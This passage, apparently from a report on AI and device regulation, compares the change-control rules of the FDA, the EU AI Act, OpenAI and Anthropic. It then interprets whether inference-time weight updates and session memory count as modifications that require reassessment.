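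| FDA change control plan | The device's purpose and the plan | Listed changes that pass the agreed tests | The FDA reviews the plan; the company tests each change | A significant change outside the plan |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The purpose and the documented limits | Changes the provider determined in advance | The provider or an independent body | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose |
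| OpenAI | The model and how OpenAI deploys it | Anything that leaves earlier reports applicable | OpenAI | A significant change in deployment |
| Anthropic | The last model it fully assessed | Improvements below the thresholds | Anthropic | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of improvements |

### Whether a session's memory is a modification

None of the provisions described above settles whether a memory that resets after each session changes the product at all. What follows is interpretation.

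The argument against counting weight changes during inference as modifications is that the program making them stays fixed. Conversations also affect how frozen chatbots respond, and requiring a new approval for every conversation would be absurd. On this view, the contents of a Gated DeltaNet memory are temporary data, like the numbers in a calculator's display.

Read literally, the FAA's definition suggests the opposite, because it depends on whether an algorithm adapts in the operational environment. A test-time training layer does, even if its changes are erased an hour later. The preamble to the EU AI Act similarly describes adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system change while in use. A system with such a layer might therefore count as one that continues to learn, and its provider would then have to describe the changes in advance to qualify for the exception.

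The case for calling a weight change during inference a modification is stronger for session adapters and per-prompt training, which change how the model's ordinary layers compute. It is strongest for updates that persist and reach other users. If an operator starts carrying memory states over from one session to the next, an assessment that assumed they would reset no longer describes the product.

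The provider of a high-risk system in the EU can reasonably claim that it assessed the changes users will cause if it tested the system with updates on, over sessions as long as real ones. That claim is hard to defend if it tested with updates off. Arguing that the session's memory is not a modification would help little, because Article 15 also requires a high-risk system to stay accurate and robust throughout its life. If a single session can make the system unsafe, the original version may already have failed that requirement.
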